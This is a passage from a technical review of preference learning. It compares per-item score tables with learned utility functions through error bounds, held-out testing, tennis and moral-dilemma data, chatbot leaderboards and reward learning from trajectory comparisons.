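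| Features | Bound for the learned function | Number of items at which the table's bound is equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.40 | about 1,585 |
| 128 | 0.93 | about 8,700 |

Neither method works in the last row, so that row isn't evidence for tables. With 10,000 comparisons among 8,700 items, each item appears in an average of 2.3 comparisons. If the pairs were chosen at random, many items would appear in none, and connecting all the items would take about 39,000 comparisons.

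Luo and colleagues derive the same boundary for the combined model, but there it separates two sources of error within one model. Most of the error comes from the unknown function below the boundary and from the individual item numbers above it. Using the boundary to compare a table with a network requires several further cautions.

Constants matter a great deal at realistic sample sizes. If the learned function's constant is twice the table's, the crossover moves from 100 items to 400. The combined model's bound also has a factor of (log N)², which is about 85 when N is 10,000, so the bound alone guarantees nothing useful at that size.

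The two bounds also apply to different errors. The table's bound limits the average error over the pairs people compared, while the learned function's bound limits the average error over the range of possible features, including those of items nobody has compared. The table has no such bound for new items.

Both bounds describe the worst case, which for the learned function is the hardest function to estimate with the given smoothness. Real preferences may be much simpler. A linear score has one parameter per feature, so its error is of order √(d/N) if the features are well spread out. With 128 features and 10,000 comparisons, that is 0.11, compared with 0.93 for an arbitrary smooth function. The table's bound is smaller than the linear score's only when there are fewer than 128 items.

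Real features may also have low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the items lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The length of an embedding therefore isn't enough to determine the crossover. If 128 features describe items that differ in only two ways, and the method can exploit this, the crossover could be close to 100 items instead of 8,700.

The bound for the learned function also assumes that the features determine the score. If two drinks have the same amount of sugar but different flavours, a function of sugar must give them the same score, and more comparisons will not reduce its error on that pair. A table's error keeps falling, so with enough comparisons of a fixed set of items, the table becomes more accurate than the function if the features omit something that affects the score.

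### Margin and connectivity

In many applications the order of two items matters more than the exact gap between them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a bound on how often a learned score orders two random items correctly. The bound covers tables, linear scores and neural networks.

The bound depends on margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the true gap between its scores. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the order is right. Connectivity, written λ, measures how well errors that would affect the test items can be detected from the training comparisons. It is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of score functions that the method could learn. The numerator is the average squared difference between the gaps the two functions predict for the training pairs, and the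 denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores over the test items. A low value means that two functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons but disagree widely on the test items.

For a table tested on all its items equally, the connectivity λ is n times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian (λ₂ in Shah and colleagues' analysis). For a linear score, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features. In the drinks example, if the test items are A, B and C, connectivity is 1.5 for both a table and a linear function of sugar. If D and E join the test, the table's connectivity falls to zero, because the scores of D and E could be anything. The linear function's connectivity falls to 0.1, which is still positive because the tastings of A, B and C constrain the slope, and the same slope applies to D and E. It is small because a slight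 error in the slope becomes a large error at ten spoonfuls.

For any threshold k above zero, the theorem states that

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D·C/(k²λ),

where D is a constant and C measures the complexity of the set of functions and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The argument sets aside every pair whose margin is below k. The learned score can misorder one of the remaining pairs only if its error exceeds k, and the share of pairs with such an error can't exceed the average squared error divided by k². Low connectivity raises the limit on that squared error.

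The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose the true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the average squared error in a gap is 0.04. Even the best choice of k then guarantees an accuracy of only about 57%, although independent normal errors of that size would give about 96%. For a table, the theorem's bound on the squared error also falls no faster than 1/√N, while Shah and colleagues' bound falls like 1/N. The theorem is useful because it shows which properties of the data matter for every kind of score function.

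The simplest version assumes the method can learn the true score. If it can't, part of the resulting error is also divided by λ, so low connectivity can magnify it.

### Experiments with known scores

Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on 16 artificial items, each with 128 random features. Any item could be the context for a question or one of its possible answers. They used a small neural network to define the true score of each answer in each context, then trained another network with the same architecture on simulated comparisons. A table would need only 256 numbers for this task, so the experiments test the theorem but don't show that a network is needed.

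To study margins, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. The network then ordered the answers more accurately. Most of the improvement came from pairs whose original scores were closest, and the improvement shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

The connectivity experiments varied how the losing answers were drawn. When nearly all the losers were very poor answers, or nearly all were very good ones, both connectivity and accuracy were low. But high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. One would expect this from a worst-case measure, since the function that the comparisons fail to determine may not be the true one.

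A third experiment used a distribution of losing answers chosen to maximise connectivity. Connectivity rose at every scale of the true scores, but accuracy improved only when the margins were large. With small margins, people's choices are close to coin flips, and a better spread of comparisons can't make up for that.

Another simulation used preferences that no single score per answer could reproduce. The network's scores approached the same target as before, but its predicted probabilities remained less accurate. After 131,072 comparisons, their average error was 6.6 percentage points, against 2.8 when the Bradley–Terry model held. More comparisons don't remove the error that comes from giving each answer a single score.

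Large margins help when the goal is to get the order right, because a moderate error then leaves the order unchanged. They also make individual judgments more reliable. In an example by Sun and colleagues with normally distributed scores, people choose the better of two answers 67.5% of the time when the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 84.3% of the time when it is about 3.2. For measuring the size of a gap, Sun and colleagues advise comparing answers with similar scores, because a result that was nearly certain beforehand is almost useless for that purpose. A collection of comparisons therefore benefits from items that span a wide range of quality, with enough comparisons between neighbours to measure the distances.

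### Choosing which comparisons to make

Most of the results so far concern comparisons planned in advance. An active method uses earlier answers to choose the next comparison, which greatly reduces the number a table needs when people never contradict themselves. Finding the complete order of 1,000 items requires comparing each pair of neighbours in that order directly, because no other comparison can show which of the two is better. Working through the 499,500 possible pairs in random order would take about 499,000 comparisons to cover all the neighbours. Merge sort uses earlier answers to cover them in at most 8,977 comparisons.

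When answers are noisy, the circuit analogy shows where an extra comparison would help most. In the barbell design, the two groups of 50 items are connected only by a single pair, which is compared about four times. Adding 100 comparisons of that pair increases the total number of comparisons by only 1% but reduces the largest error from 1.03 to 0.34. Spreading the 100 over different pairs, each with one item from each group, would be safer because the result would depend less on any peculiarity of two items.

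In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Luise Ge, Brendan Juba and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik (2024) show that, for linear scores and under suitable conditions, a passive method, which has to take the comparisons it is given, can learn efficiently to predict the answers to new questions of the same kind. But for many distributions of questions it can't recover the weights, even if the answers contain no mistakes. An active method, which chooses its comparisons, can recover them efficiently.

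For example, suppose that in every training pair one drink has more sugar and more lemon, and the person always chooses it. Any positive weights on sugar and lemon predict all these answers, so the comparisons don't reveal how much lemon is worth a spoonful of sugar. An active method can test that trade directly. If a spoonful is worth between zero and one slice of lemon, the first question can be a choice between a spoonful and half a slice. Each error-free answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024 of a slice. If the amounts of lemon were chosen at random, it would take about 2,000 answers to narrow the range that far on average.

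Noise removes much of this advantage. As the range shrinks, the two options become almost equally good, and under the Bradley–Terry model the answers approach coin flips. If the features are bounded, the error in the weights can't fall faster than 1/√N, no matter which questions are asked. Good questions can still reduce the constant factor considerably, and they can reveal weights that badly chosen ones never would.

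Maximising connectivity directly is difficult for networks, because Pukdee and colleagues' method requires the true scores to choose the comparisons. A common substitute is to train several models and ask people to compare the pairs on which the models disagree. For example, the linear score and the version with a cubic subtracted give D only moderately different chances of beating A, so one tasting of D against A hardly separates them. E's chance of beating A is 0.9995 under the linear score and practically zero under the other. If the two functions seemed equally plausible beforehand, a single loss for E would leave odds of about 2,000 to 1 against the linear score.

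But the models disagree most about E because it is so unlike any drink that anyone has tasted. If nobody will ever serve a drink with ten spoonfuls of sugar, we learn a lot about the function from the comparison but little of practical use. Tasting D would separate the two functions less sharply, but it might do more to make the scores accurate for drinks that people order.

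## Tests that put tables and learned functions on the same data

The error bounds in the previous section depend on how smooth the true utility function is and how much information the features carry about utility, and nobody knows either in advance. An experimenter can compare a table and a learned function on a particular collection of items by fitting both to the same comparisons and testing which better predicts held-out comparisons. The result can depend on which comparisons the experimenter holds out.

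### Holding out pairs, items and groups

Suppose a person tastes ten drinks with one to ten spoonfuls of sugar and compares each of the 45 pairs once. The sweeter drink always wins, except when it is the drink with ten spoonfuls, which loses to all the others because it has a flavour the person dislikes. We fit both a table with a normal prior and a linear score whose only feature is sugar.

We can start by holding out one comparison, fitting both models to the other 44 and predicting the missing result, then repeating this for every pair. The two drinks in a held-out pair have each been compared with the same eight other drinks. In 36 of the 45 cases, the better drink has beaten more of those eight, so the table orders the pair correctly. The other nine pairs are neighbours in the person's order and have identical records against the other eight drinks, so the table gives them equal scores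 and its prediction is a random guess. The table's expected accuracy is therefore 90%. The linear score is always higher for the sweeter drink, so it gets the nine comparisons with the disliked drink wrong and the other 36 right, an accuracy of 80%.

To hold out items instead, we remove two drinks and all 17 comparisons that include them, then predict which of the two would win. The table has no evidence about either drink, so it is right half the time. The linear score is still right 80% of the time.

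| What the test holds out | Table | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of known drinks | 90% | 80% |
| One drink, tested against the nine known drinks | 72% | 80% |
| Two drinks, tested against each other | 50% | 80% |
| All soups, tested against each other | 50% | 0% |

The table does better than the learned function when the test holds out pairs, but worse when it holds out drinks. A random split of the comparisons is usually closer to holding out pairs, as in the first row. If 100 videos appear in 5,000 comparisons and we set aside a fifth of the comparisons, each video still has about 80 in the training data. When people have judged the same pair several times, a random split may not test new pairs at all, because other judgments of the test pairs remain in the training data.

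The table gets the 72% in the second row without any information about the new drink. It gives that drink a default score of zero, so it predicts a preference for the known drink only if the known drink is above average, and this rule works fairly well. The 72% is therefore not evidence of generalisation, and an item split should report comparisons between two new items separately from those between a new item and a known one.

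For the last row, suppose the person always prefers the less sweet of two soups, and we fit both models to the drinks alone. The linear score is wrong about every pair of soups, while the table does no better than chance. A random item split over drinks and soups together would leave some soups in the training data and hide how badly a function learned from drinks transfers to soups. Holding out whole groups also keeps near-copies, such as two edits of the same video, from falling on opposite sides of the split and making the test too easy.

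### Tuning and the limit set by inconsistent answers

Researchers must choose some of each model's settings before the final fit. A table has the width of its prior, and a network has its size, learning rate and stopping time. For a fair test, they should choose all of these on a separate validation set and put comparable effort into each model. The validation set should use the same kind of split as the test. If it contains only items seen in training, it will favour settings that make the model rely heavily on each item's own record, and such a model predicts new items poorly.

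Accuracy also needs a ceiling to compare it with, because no model can predict the random part of people's answers. One way to estimate the ceiling is to ask the same question twice. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability q, the two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while the best possible prediction is right with probability q. With q = 0.9, the answers agree 82% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. In real data some pairs are harder than others. If the overall rate of agreement is A, the ceiling can lie anywhere between A and

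(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If the agreement rate is 82%, the ceiling can therefore be anywhere from 82% to 90%. The same calculation with answers from different people gives the ceiling for a model that doesn't know who is answering.

### Simulations with known scores

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true scores and can directly measure how far a model's estimates are from them. Fageot and colleagues compared a table, a linear score and a combined model this way. They gave 25 items random features and built each true score from a linear function of the features plus an item-specific number. They then drew 500 random pairs and simulated an answer between −1 and 1 for each, so an item took part in 40 comparisons on average. They repeated this with 100 random seeds while varying the number of features.

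The error measure was the squared error in the fitted scores divided by the squared variation in the true scores, with both sets centred on zero. It is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a model that gives every item the same score. The table did well with few features, and the linear score did well with many. The combined model did best overall, matching each of the other two where it did well.

The way the data were generated explains this pattern. If each feature has a variance of 1, the shared function contributes a variance equal to the number of features, and the item's own number contributes 1. The items' own numbers, which the linear score leaves out, therefore account for half of the variance in the true scores with one feature and less than 5% with 20.

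The combined model also had the advantage of matching the process that generated the data. The result shows how much worse the other two models do when scores have both parts, but not how often real preferences have both. All three models used a prior with a standard deviation of 1, which was correct for the weights and the items' own numbers, but in a table the prior applies to the whole score. With 15 features of variance 1, the true scores would have a standard deviation of 4, so the table's prior would pull its scores too strongly towards zero. Some of the table's error with many features may therefore come from how its prior was set.

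In a second simulation, Fageot and colleagues sorted 20 items into ten groups, like videos on channels, and used 1,000 random seeds. Each item's true score was the sum of a number for its group and a number of its own. The two numbers had equal variances, so the scores of two items in the same group had a correlation of 0.5. They tested only the table and the combined model, with varying numbers of comparisons. The combined model needed far fewer comparisons than the table to reach the same error.

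Neither simulation deliberately held out items, but some items go uncompared by chance when comparisons are scarce. With 20 random comparisons among 20 items, for example, about 12% of the items are never compared. The simulations therefore mostly measure how much shared features improve the scores of items that were compared. All the models were linear, so the results do not show whether a neural network would do even better.

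Luo and colleagues simulated a combined model with a neural network, but didn't compare it with a table or a features-only model. Each comparison ranked two to eight items. The items' own scores were drawn uniformly from −3 to 3, and the shared function was a wavy surface in two features. The densest data had 5n^1.25 comparisons for n items, or 500,000 for 10,000 items. Averaged over 300 repetitions, the errors in both the items' own scores and the shared function shrank as the number of items grew, and they shrank faster with more comparisons per item. A smoother shared function also reduced the errors, but only up to a point. This agrees with the theory, since smoothness doesn't reduce the error in the items' own scores.

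### Predicting tennis matches

Luo and colleagues compared four models on the same real tennis results. The data cover 21,385 professional men's singles matches among 389 players from 2016 to 2025. Each match has 66 features: 17 describe the match (such as its surface and round), 15 describe the players (such as their age and seeding), and 34 summarise the players' statistics over the preceding three months (including aces and double faults). They trained the models on matches up to June 2023, tuned them on the following year's matches and tested them on matches from June 2024 to July 2025.

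| Model | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Table with one fixed score per player | 60.7% |
| Player scores plus a linear function of the features | 63.4% |
| Neural network without player scores | 63.8% |
| Player scores plus a neural network | 64.6% |

The table is a true table here, and adding features clearly improves on it. The combined model also gave the best probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.218, compared with 0.25 for a model that gives every player an even chance.

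The smaller differences are less certain. If the matches were spread evenly over the years, the test period has about 2,500 of them, and the combined model's lead over the network alone is about 19 matches. If the two models picked different winners in 15% of the matches, chance alone would typically move that lead by about 19 matches. Luo and colleagues repeated the training with 30 random seeds, but this measures only the variation due to training, not the variation due to which matches fell in the test period. The table's deficit is about 98 matches, which is much harder to explain by chance.

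Most professionals who play in one year also played in earlier ones, so a split by time, unlike an item split, mainly tests predictions about known players in new circumstances. This puts a table at a disadvantage if its scores stay fixed for seven years or more while some players improve and others decline. An Elo table, which changes after every match, would have been a stronger baseline. Part of the features' advantage may come from the recent statistics, which show who is playing well now.

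The experiment also didn't test a linear function without player scores, so it can't show how much the network gains from its flexibility when player scores are absent. With player scores in both models, replacing the linear function with a network added 1.2 percentage points.

Other models besides neural networks can also be flexible alternatives to a linear function. In *The Role of Model Selection in Preference Learning*, Huelsman and Truszczynski (2021) compared neural networks with three kinds of explicit rules to see which could represent many different kinds of preference order. Lexicographic models compare options on the most important attribute and use the next one only to break ties. Preference formulas express preferences as logical conditions, and the third kind combines several such formulas, which may be ranked. Both the networks and the sets of formulas showed good potential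 as general representations, for one person's preferences and for a group's consensus. The study didn't test tables, so it helps with choosing among learned functions but not with deciding between a learned function and a table.

### Moral dilemmas

Tennis results depend on who plays better, whereas a utility function is usually meant to describe what people want. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million human choices about a self-driving car that must kill one of two groups. The groups combine 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians.

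The main baseline was a small parametric model with 22 numbers: a utility for each type of character, a penalty for having to swerve and a penalty for crossing illegally. A group's score is the sum of the numbers that apply to it. The model could be called a table of characters rather than of groups or dilemmas, so it can score a group that nobody has seen before. The model compared with it was a neural network with three hidden layers and more than 3,000 parameters.

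The researchers split the data into training and test sets by dilemma, so all the answers to one dilemma were in the same set. They also gave the two sets similar mixtures of popular and rarely answered dilemmas. Each test dilemma therefore paired two groups that had not been paired in training, but the characters were familiar, and either group could have appeared in training against other groups.

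The small model predicted well even with little data, and its accuracy hardly changed as the data grew. The network predicted poorly at first but improved with more data until it overtook the small model. With the full data, the network was right 76.8% of the time and the small model 75.6%. The test set had about three million choices, so this 1.2-point gap means more than it would in a test on a year of tennis matches.

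The network's advantage came from patterns that a sum of character utilities can't express. For example, when people choose between a girl and an old woman, adding another woman to each side doesn't change the difference between the two sums, so the small model predicts the same choice. In the data, though, the addition made people less likely to favor the girl's side when that side was crossing illegally, as if they excused children who break the rules without an adult. A new experiment mostly confirmed the effect, with three of the four predicted differences statistically significant.

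Agrawal and colleagues used the network's predictions to find such patterns and added them to the small model as features. Six general contrasts, such as humans against animals and young against old, raised the small model's accuracy to 76.0%. Further contrasts and combinations raised it to 76.8%, level with the network. Giving the six contrasts to the network as inputs helped when data were scarce but made almost no difference when data were plentiful. So with enough choices to learn from, the network could learn these contrasts from simple counts of characters, without a person supplying them.

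But the network received both groups at once, with separate inputs for the left and right sides, and computed the probability of a choice directly. It didn't have to give each group a single score, so it wasn't a utility function in the sense used for the other models. Some of its advantage over the small model may come from that freedom, which a reward model with the usual design doesn't have.

The study also includes a true table, which predicts each dilemma's result from the answers people gave to that same dilemma. It could not have made predictions for the held-out dilemmas because it had no answers to them. Its accuracy was 80.4%, higher than the network's, but Agrawal and colleagues calculated this on the same answers that had filled the table. Suppose three people answer a dilemma and each has a 75% chance of giving the more common answer. The majority answer among the three will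 match 81% of their answers on average, but it can't predict a fourth person's answer more than 75% of the time. The 80.4% is useful as a ceiling, since no model that makes one prediction per dilemma could do better on those answers.

A table entry can mislead even when it is based on hundreds of answers. In one dilemma, the car was heading for four humans, and swerving would have killed a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants let the humans die, compared with between 11.3% and 25.5% in 44 similar dilemmas. The network predicted 16.8% for the first dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% as noise, but ordinary sampling error can't produce so large a discrepancy in 649 independent answers, so a recording fault or repeated answers seem more likely. A table would have stored the 99.4%, while the network's shared weights kept its prediction close to the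 results for similar dilemmas.

### Choices between gambles

A small model can also contain a neural network. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, in which people choose between gambles. They used neural networks to implement theories of decision-making and constrained them to keep the results interpretable. They therefore compared theories of different flexibility, none of which was a table of gambles.

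Expected utility theory is an example of such a constraint. Under this theory, a gamble with an even chance of £100 or nothing is worth ½u(£100) + ½u(£0). A network can learn the function u from choices, while the theory fixes the rule for combining its outputs with the probabilities. Evidence about £100 in one gamble then applies to every other gamble with that prize. A less constrained network could take all the prizes and probabilities as inputs and learn how to combine them too. It could then represent people who give too much weight to small probabilities, but it would have to learn that rule from data instead of taking it from the theory. The same trade-off appeared in the moral dilemmas, where the 22-number model did better on small samples and the network did better on large ones.

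### A table that changes with the prompt

Chatbot rankings usually come from true tables. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes the common practice of using people's votes to fit a Bradley–Terry model with one score per chatbot. Each score averages over every kind of request, so it can hide differences between tasks. For example, a chatbot that excels at mathematics may write dull stories.

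Fitting a separate table for each topic takes a lot of votes. In Chatbot Arena, only 0.6% of the prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would mean collecting around a million votes in total. A narrower topic would need an even larger total.

Their alternative is a language model that reads a prompt and computes a whole table for it. They removed the part of the model that predicts the next word and put in a linear layer with one output per chatbot. Chatbot i's score on prompt z is then

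u(i, z) = wᵢ · h(z) + bᵢ,

where h(z) is the model's hidden representation of the prompt, and wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that belong to that chatbot. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If the weights wᵢ were all zero, the scores would be the same for every prompt, and the model would be an ordinary table.

Frick and colleagues trained networks with 135 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 1.5 million votes about 130 chatbots, then tested them on 41,507 held-out votes involving 34 widely used chatbots. The baseline was a true table, the ordinary average ranking. Its loss was only slightly lower than that of a model that gave every outcome the same probability. The best network's further improvement over the table was several times as large. Larger networks and more training votes both helped.

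This is strong evidence that the ranking of chatbots depends on the prompt. The only baselines were the average table and the equal-probability model, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain requires a language model. Separate tables for broad topics, such as mathematics and creative writing, might capture part of it.

The network can also produce a ranking for a topic by combining its predictions for many prompts. For mathematics and for prompts in Chinese, combining predictions for 100 to 250 prompts brought it close to a table fitted to the topic's own votes, which requires thousands of votes. The network needed no new votes on those prompts, but it had already learned from the large general collection.

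In a live trial in January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four versions of their model in Chatbot Arena as if they were chatbots. Each version passed every prompt to whichever of 34 real chatbots it scored highest for that prompt. A table of average scores would have sent every prompt to the same chatbot. All four versions beat the strongest of the 34. The best version scored 1,389 against 1,364, and a 25-point lead on the Elo scale corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. The lead was 51 points when the researchers compared each system's worst category, which suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding chatbots' weak subjects.

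All these tests used new prompts with chatbots that were already in the training data. The network identifies each chatbot only by its position in the list of outputs, so although it is a learned function of the prompt, it works like a table for the chatbots. It can't score a newly released chatbot until people have voted on its answers.

Frick and colleagues also tested prompts from a different source, which comes closer to holding out a whole group. These prompts came from LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, with answers that a program can check. The 7-billion-parameter version chose a chatbot for each question and scored 59.3. The best single chatbot in the pool, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.2, so choosing by prompt gained almost nothing. The smaller versions scored between 54.9 and 58.4, below the two best single chatbots,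 although the paper says the smaller versions match or exceed the top ones.

Still, someone relying on an average table would not have known beforehand which chatbot would do best on LiveBench. Scores in the pool ranged from 22.1 to 59.2, and one version of ChatGPT-4o scored only 49.4. A fairer comparison would have been with the chatbot that the average table ranked first in that pool, whatever its LiveBench score.

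## Comparisons of behaviour, where a table of states can score new trajectories

A table that lists a score for each item has no score for a new item. But some items share parts, and a table of scores for those parts can score a combination that nobody has compared. The main example is a trajectory, a record of the states that a robot or game-playing program passed through and the actions it took.

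In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, by trying actions and favouring those that lead to more reward. Writing a suitable reward function by hand is often difficult. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches two short trajectories and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, and the policy trains on the model's rewards. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method with neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots, teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons. They repeatedly trained the policy, had people compare examples of its latest behaviour and refitted the reward model. Many later studies use the same loop.

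### A table of states is a linear function of visit counts

The usual model gives each state s a reward r(s) and scores a trajectory τ by adding up the rewards of the states it visits. If the trajectory visits state s a total of n(s) times, its score is

u(τ) = Σ r(s) · n(s),

where the sum runs over all states. This is a linear score whose features are the visit counts and whose weights are the rewards in the table. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this model but count visits to each pair of a state and an action, so that the reward can depend on what the robot does in a state.

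Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that τ beats another trajectory τ′ are

Σ r(s) · [n(s) − n′(s)].

Only differences in visit counts affect the prediction, so a state that both trajectories visit equally often has no effect. A single answer doesn't reveal which of the states with different visit counts the person liked or disliked. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

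When τ wins over τ′, the update rule for linear scores changes r(s) by η(1 − p)[n(s) − n′(s)], which also changes the score of every other trajectory that passes through s. A table of whole trajectories would change only the scores of τ and τ′, and it would need far more rows. On a 10 × 10 grid, a table of states needs 100 numbers, but with four possible moves at each step, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 moves from each starting cell.

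The saving depends on the assumption that a trajectory's utility is the sum of the utilities of its states. If a robot has to pick up a key before it goes to a door, visiting the door first produces the same state counts as visiting it second. The model can score the two orders differently only if the state description includes whether the robot has the key.

### Six cells and two comparisons

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of six cells.

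| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The agent starts in cell 1 and at each step either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. A person judges each of two pairs of trajectories four times. The person prefers trajectory 1–2–2 to 1–4–4 three times out of four, and 1–2–3 to 1–2–2 three times out of four.

In the first pair, one trajectory visits cell 2 twice where the other visits cell 4 twice. The log odds are again 1.10, so 2[r(2) − r(4)] = 1.10 and cell 2 is worth 0.55 more than cell 4. In the second pair, one trajectory visits cell 3 where the other visits cell 2, so cell 3 is worth 1.10 more than cell 2.

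These two differences are enough to predict the result of 1–2–3–3 against 1–2–2–2, although nobody has compared either trajectory with anything. 1–2–3–3 visits cell 3 twice where 1–2–2–2 makes two extra visits to cell 2, which gives a gap of 2.20 and a 90% chance that 1–2–3–3 wins. A table of whole trajectories gives even odds because it has no data on either one. In general, the comparisons determine the prediction for a new pair if its difference in visit counts is a weighted sum of the differences in the pairs already judged.

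The comparisons provide no information about the reward of cell 1, which every trajectory visits exactly once, or of cells 5 and 6, which no trajectory visits. A table with a weak normal prior gives all three cells a reward of zero. A function of each cell's column and row gives different estimates. The next table shows the rewards from the simplest such function, a linear one, with the average reward of cells 2, 3 and 4 set to zero in both models.

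| Cell | Table of states | Linear function of column and row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in every trajectory) | 0 | −1.28 |
| 2 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| 5 (never visited) | 0 | 0.37 |
| 6 (never visited) | 0 | 1.46 |

Both models fit the eight judgments equally well. In the linear function, moving one column to the right adds 1.10 to the reward. Cell 2 is one column to the right of cell 4 and one row above it, but its reward is only 0.55 higher, so moving down a row must add 0.55. Cell 6 is in the right-hand column and the lower row, so it gets the highest reward on the grid. If cell 6 is a hole in the floor, a policy trained on these rewards will steer the robot into it.

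A neural network that takes the column and row as input gives cell 6 the same reward if it fits a plane to the judgments, and a different reward if it fits a nonlinear function. If the input is instead a one-hot code for the cell, the reward for cell 6 depends on the network's random starting weights, as the score of an untasted drink did.

A table with a prior centred on zero can't give an unvisited cell the highest reward, as long as the trajectories in each pair are equally long. Each comparison then adds as much reward to some cells as it takes from others, so the rewards sum to zero. Unvisited cells stay at zero, so unless every reward is zero, at least one cell that appeared in the comparisons has a positive reward. A policy trained on the table will therefore take the robot to cell 3 and keep it there, even if the unvisited cell 6 is actually the best place on the grid.

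Unlike the overall level of the drinks' scores, the overall level of the rewards can matter. Adding the same number to every state's reward doesn't change the predictions for equally long trajectories, but it can change the best policy if a task can end early. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal forever. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that, without a fix for this problem, the usual model performed catastrophically in gridworlds that could end early.

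### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Knox and colleagues also question whether people add up the rewards within a clip. Suppose again that each step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

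Their alternative assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If every action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given state onwards. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has spent two steps and needs two more to undo them. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the first clip.

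In the six-cell example, someone who wants the robot to reach cell 6 might prefer 1–2–3 to 1–2–2 because cell 3 is next to cell 6. A model that adds up rewards explains this choice by a higher reward in cell 3 than in cell 2. The regret model can explain it by a high reward in cell 6, which neither trajectory visits. Under the regret model, a trajectory's score is not a linear function of its visit counts, because V depends on the rewards of other states.

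Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Players gained 50 for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each step depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rewards as amounts of money and then compared pairs of short clips. After exclusions, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. Both models used the game's true rewards, with only their scale fitted to the data. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for giving each clip a 50% chance of being preferred.

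The researchers then hid the rewards and learned them from the preferences, using a linear reward function under both models. With about 180 preferences or more, both models led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the preferences to help the summed-reward model, and without those, the summed-reward model led to policies worse than random movement. In another test, on 100 randomly generated gridworlds, each model learned from simulated preferences that followed its own assumptions. The regret model reached near-optimal performance more often at every sample size.

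The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, so it had an advantage in this study, which trained its participants and excluded those who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. People comparing clips of an unfamiliar machine may instead judge mostly by what they see happen. The regret model also takes more computation to fit, because V changes whenever the rewards do. Knox and colleagues approximated V with a set of policies prepared in advance.

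Their theoretical results include a case like the gambles in the von Neumann–Morgenstern recipe. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Someone who judges only the outcomes, and never makes a mistake, ranks the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is better only if the prize exceeds 10. No number of these comparisons can show which action is better, whether the rewards are stored in a table or a network. Comparisons of the decisions would show it, because someone who judges by regret prefers the better action even when it turns out worse.

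### Trees and networks trained on the same preferences

An aircraft's position and speed vary continuously, so a table can't have a row for every state. A reward tree is a decision tree whose thresholds divide the states into regions, so it is in effect a small table with one row per region.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) builds the tree in stages. It first fits a Bradley–Terry table with one score per trajectory, then divides each trajectory's score equally among its steps. A region's reward is the average score of the steps inside it. The method adds whichever threshold most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences, then removes thresholds that don't help.

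They compared these trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks: joining another aircraft in formation, chasing one that turns at random, and landing. A program used the true reward to generate 1,000 preferences among 200 trajectories. The next table shows the median result of ten repeats. A value of 0 means the policy did as well as one given the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than random actions.

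| Task | Neural network | Tree | Tree with an older splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Chase | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Land | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

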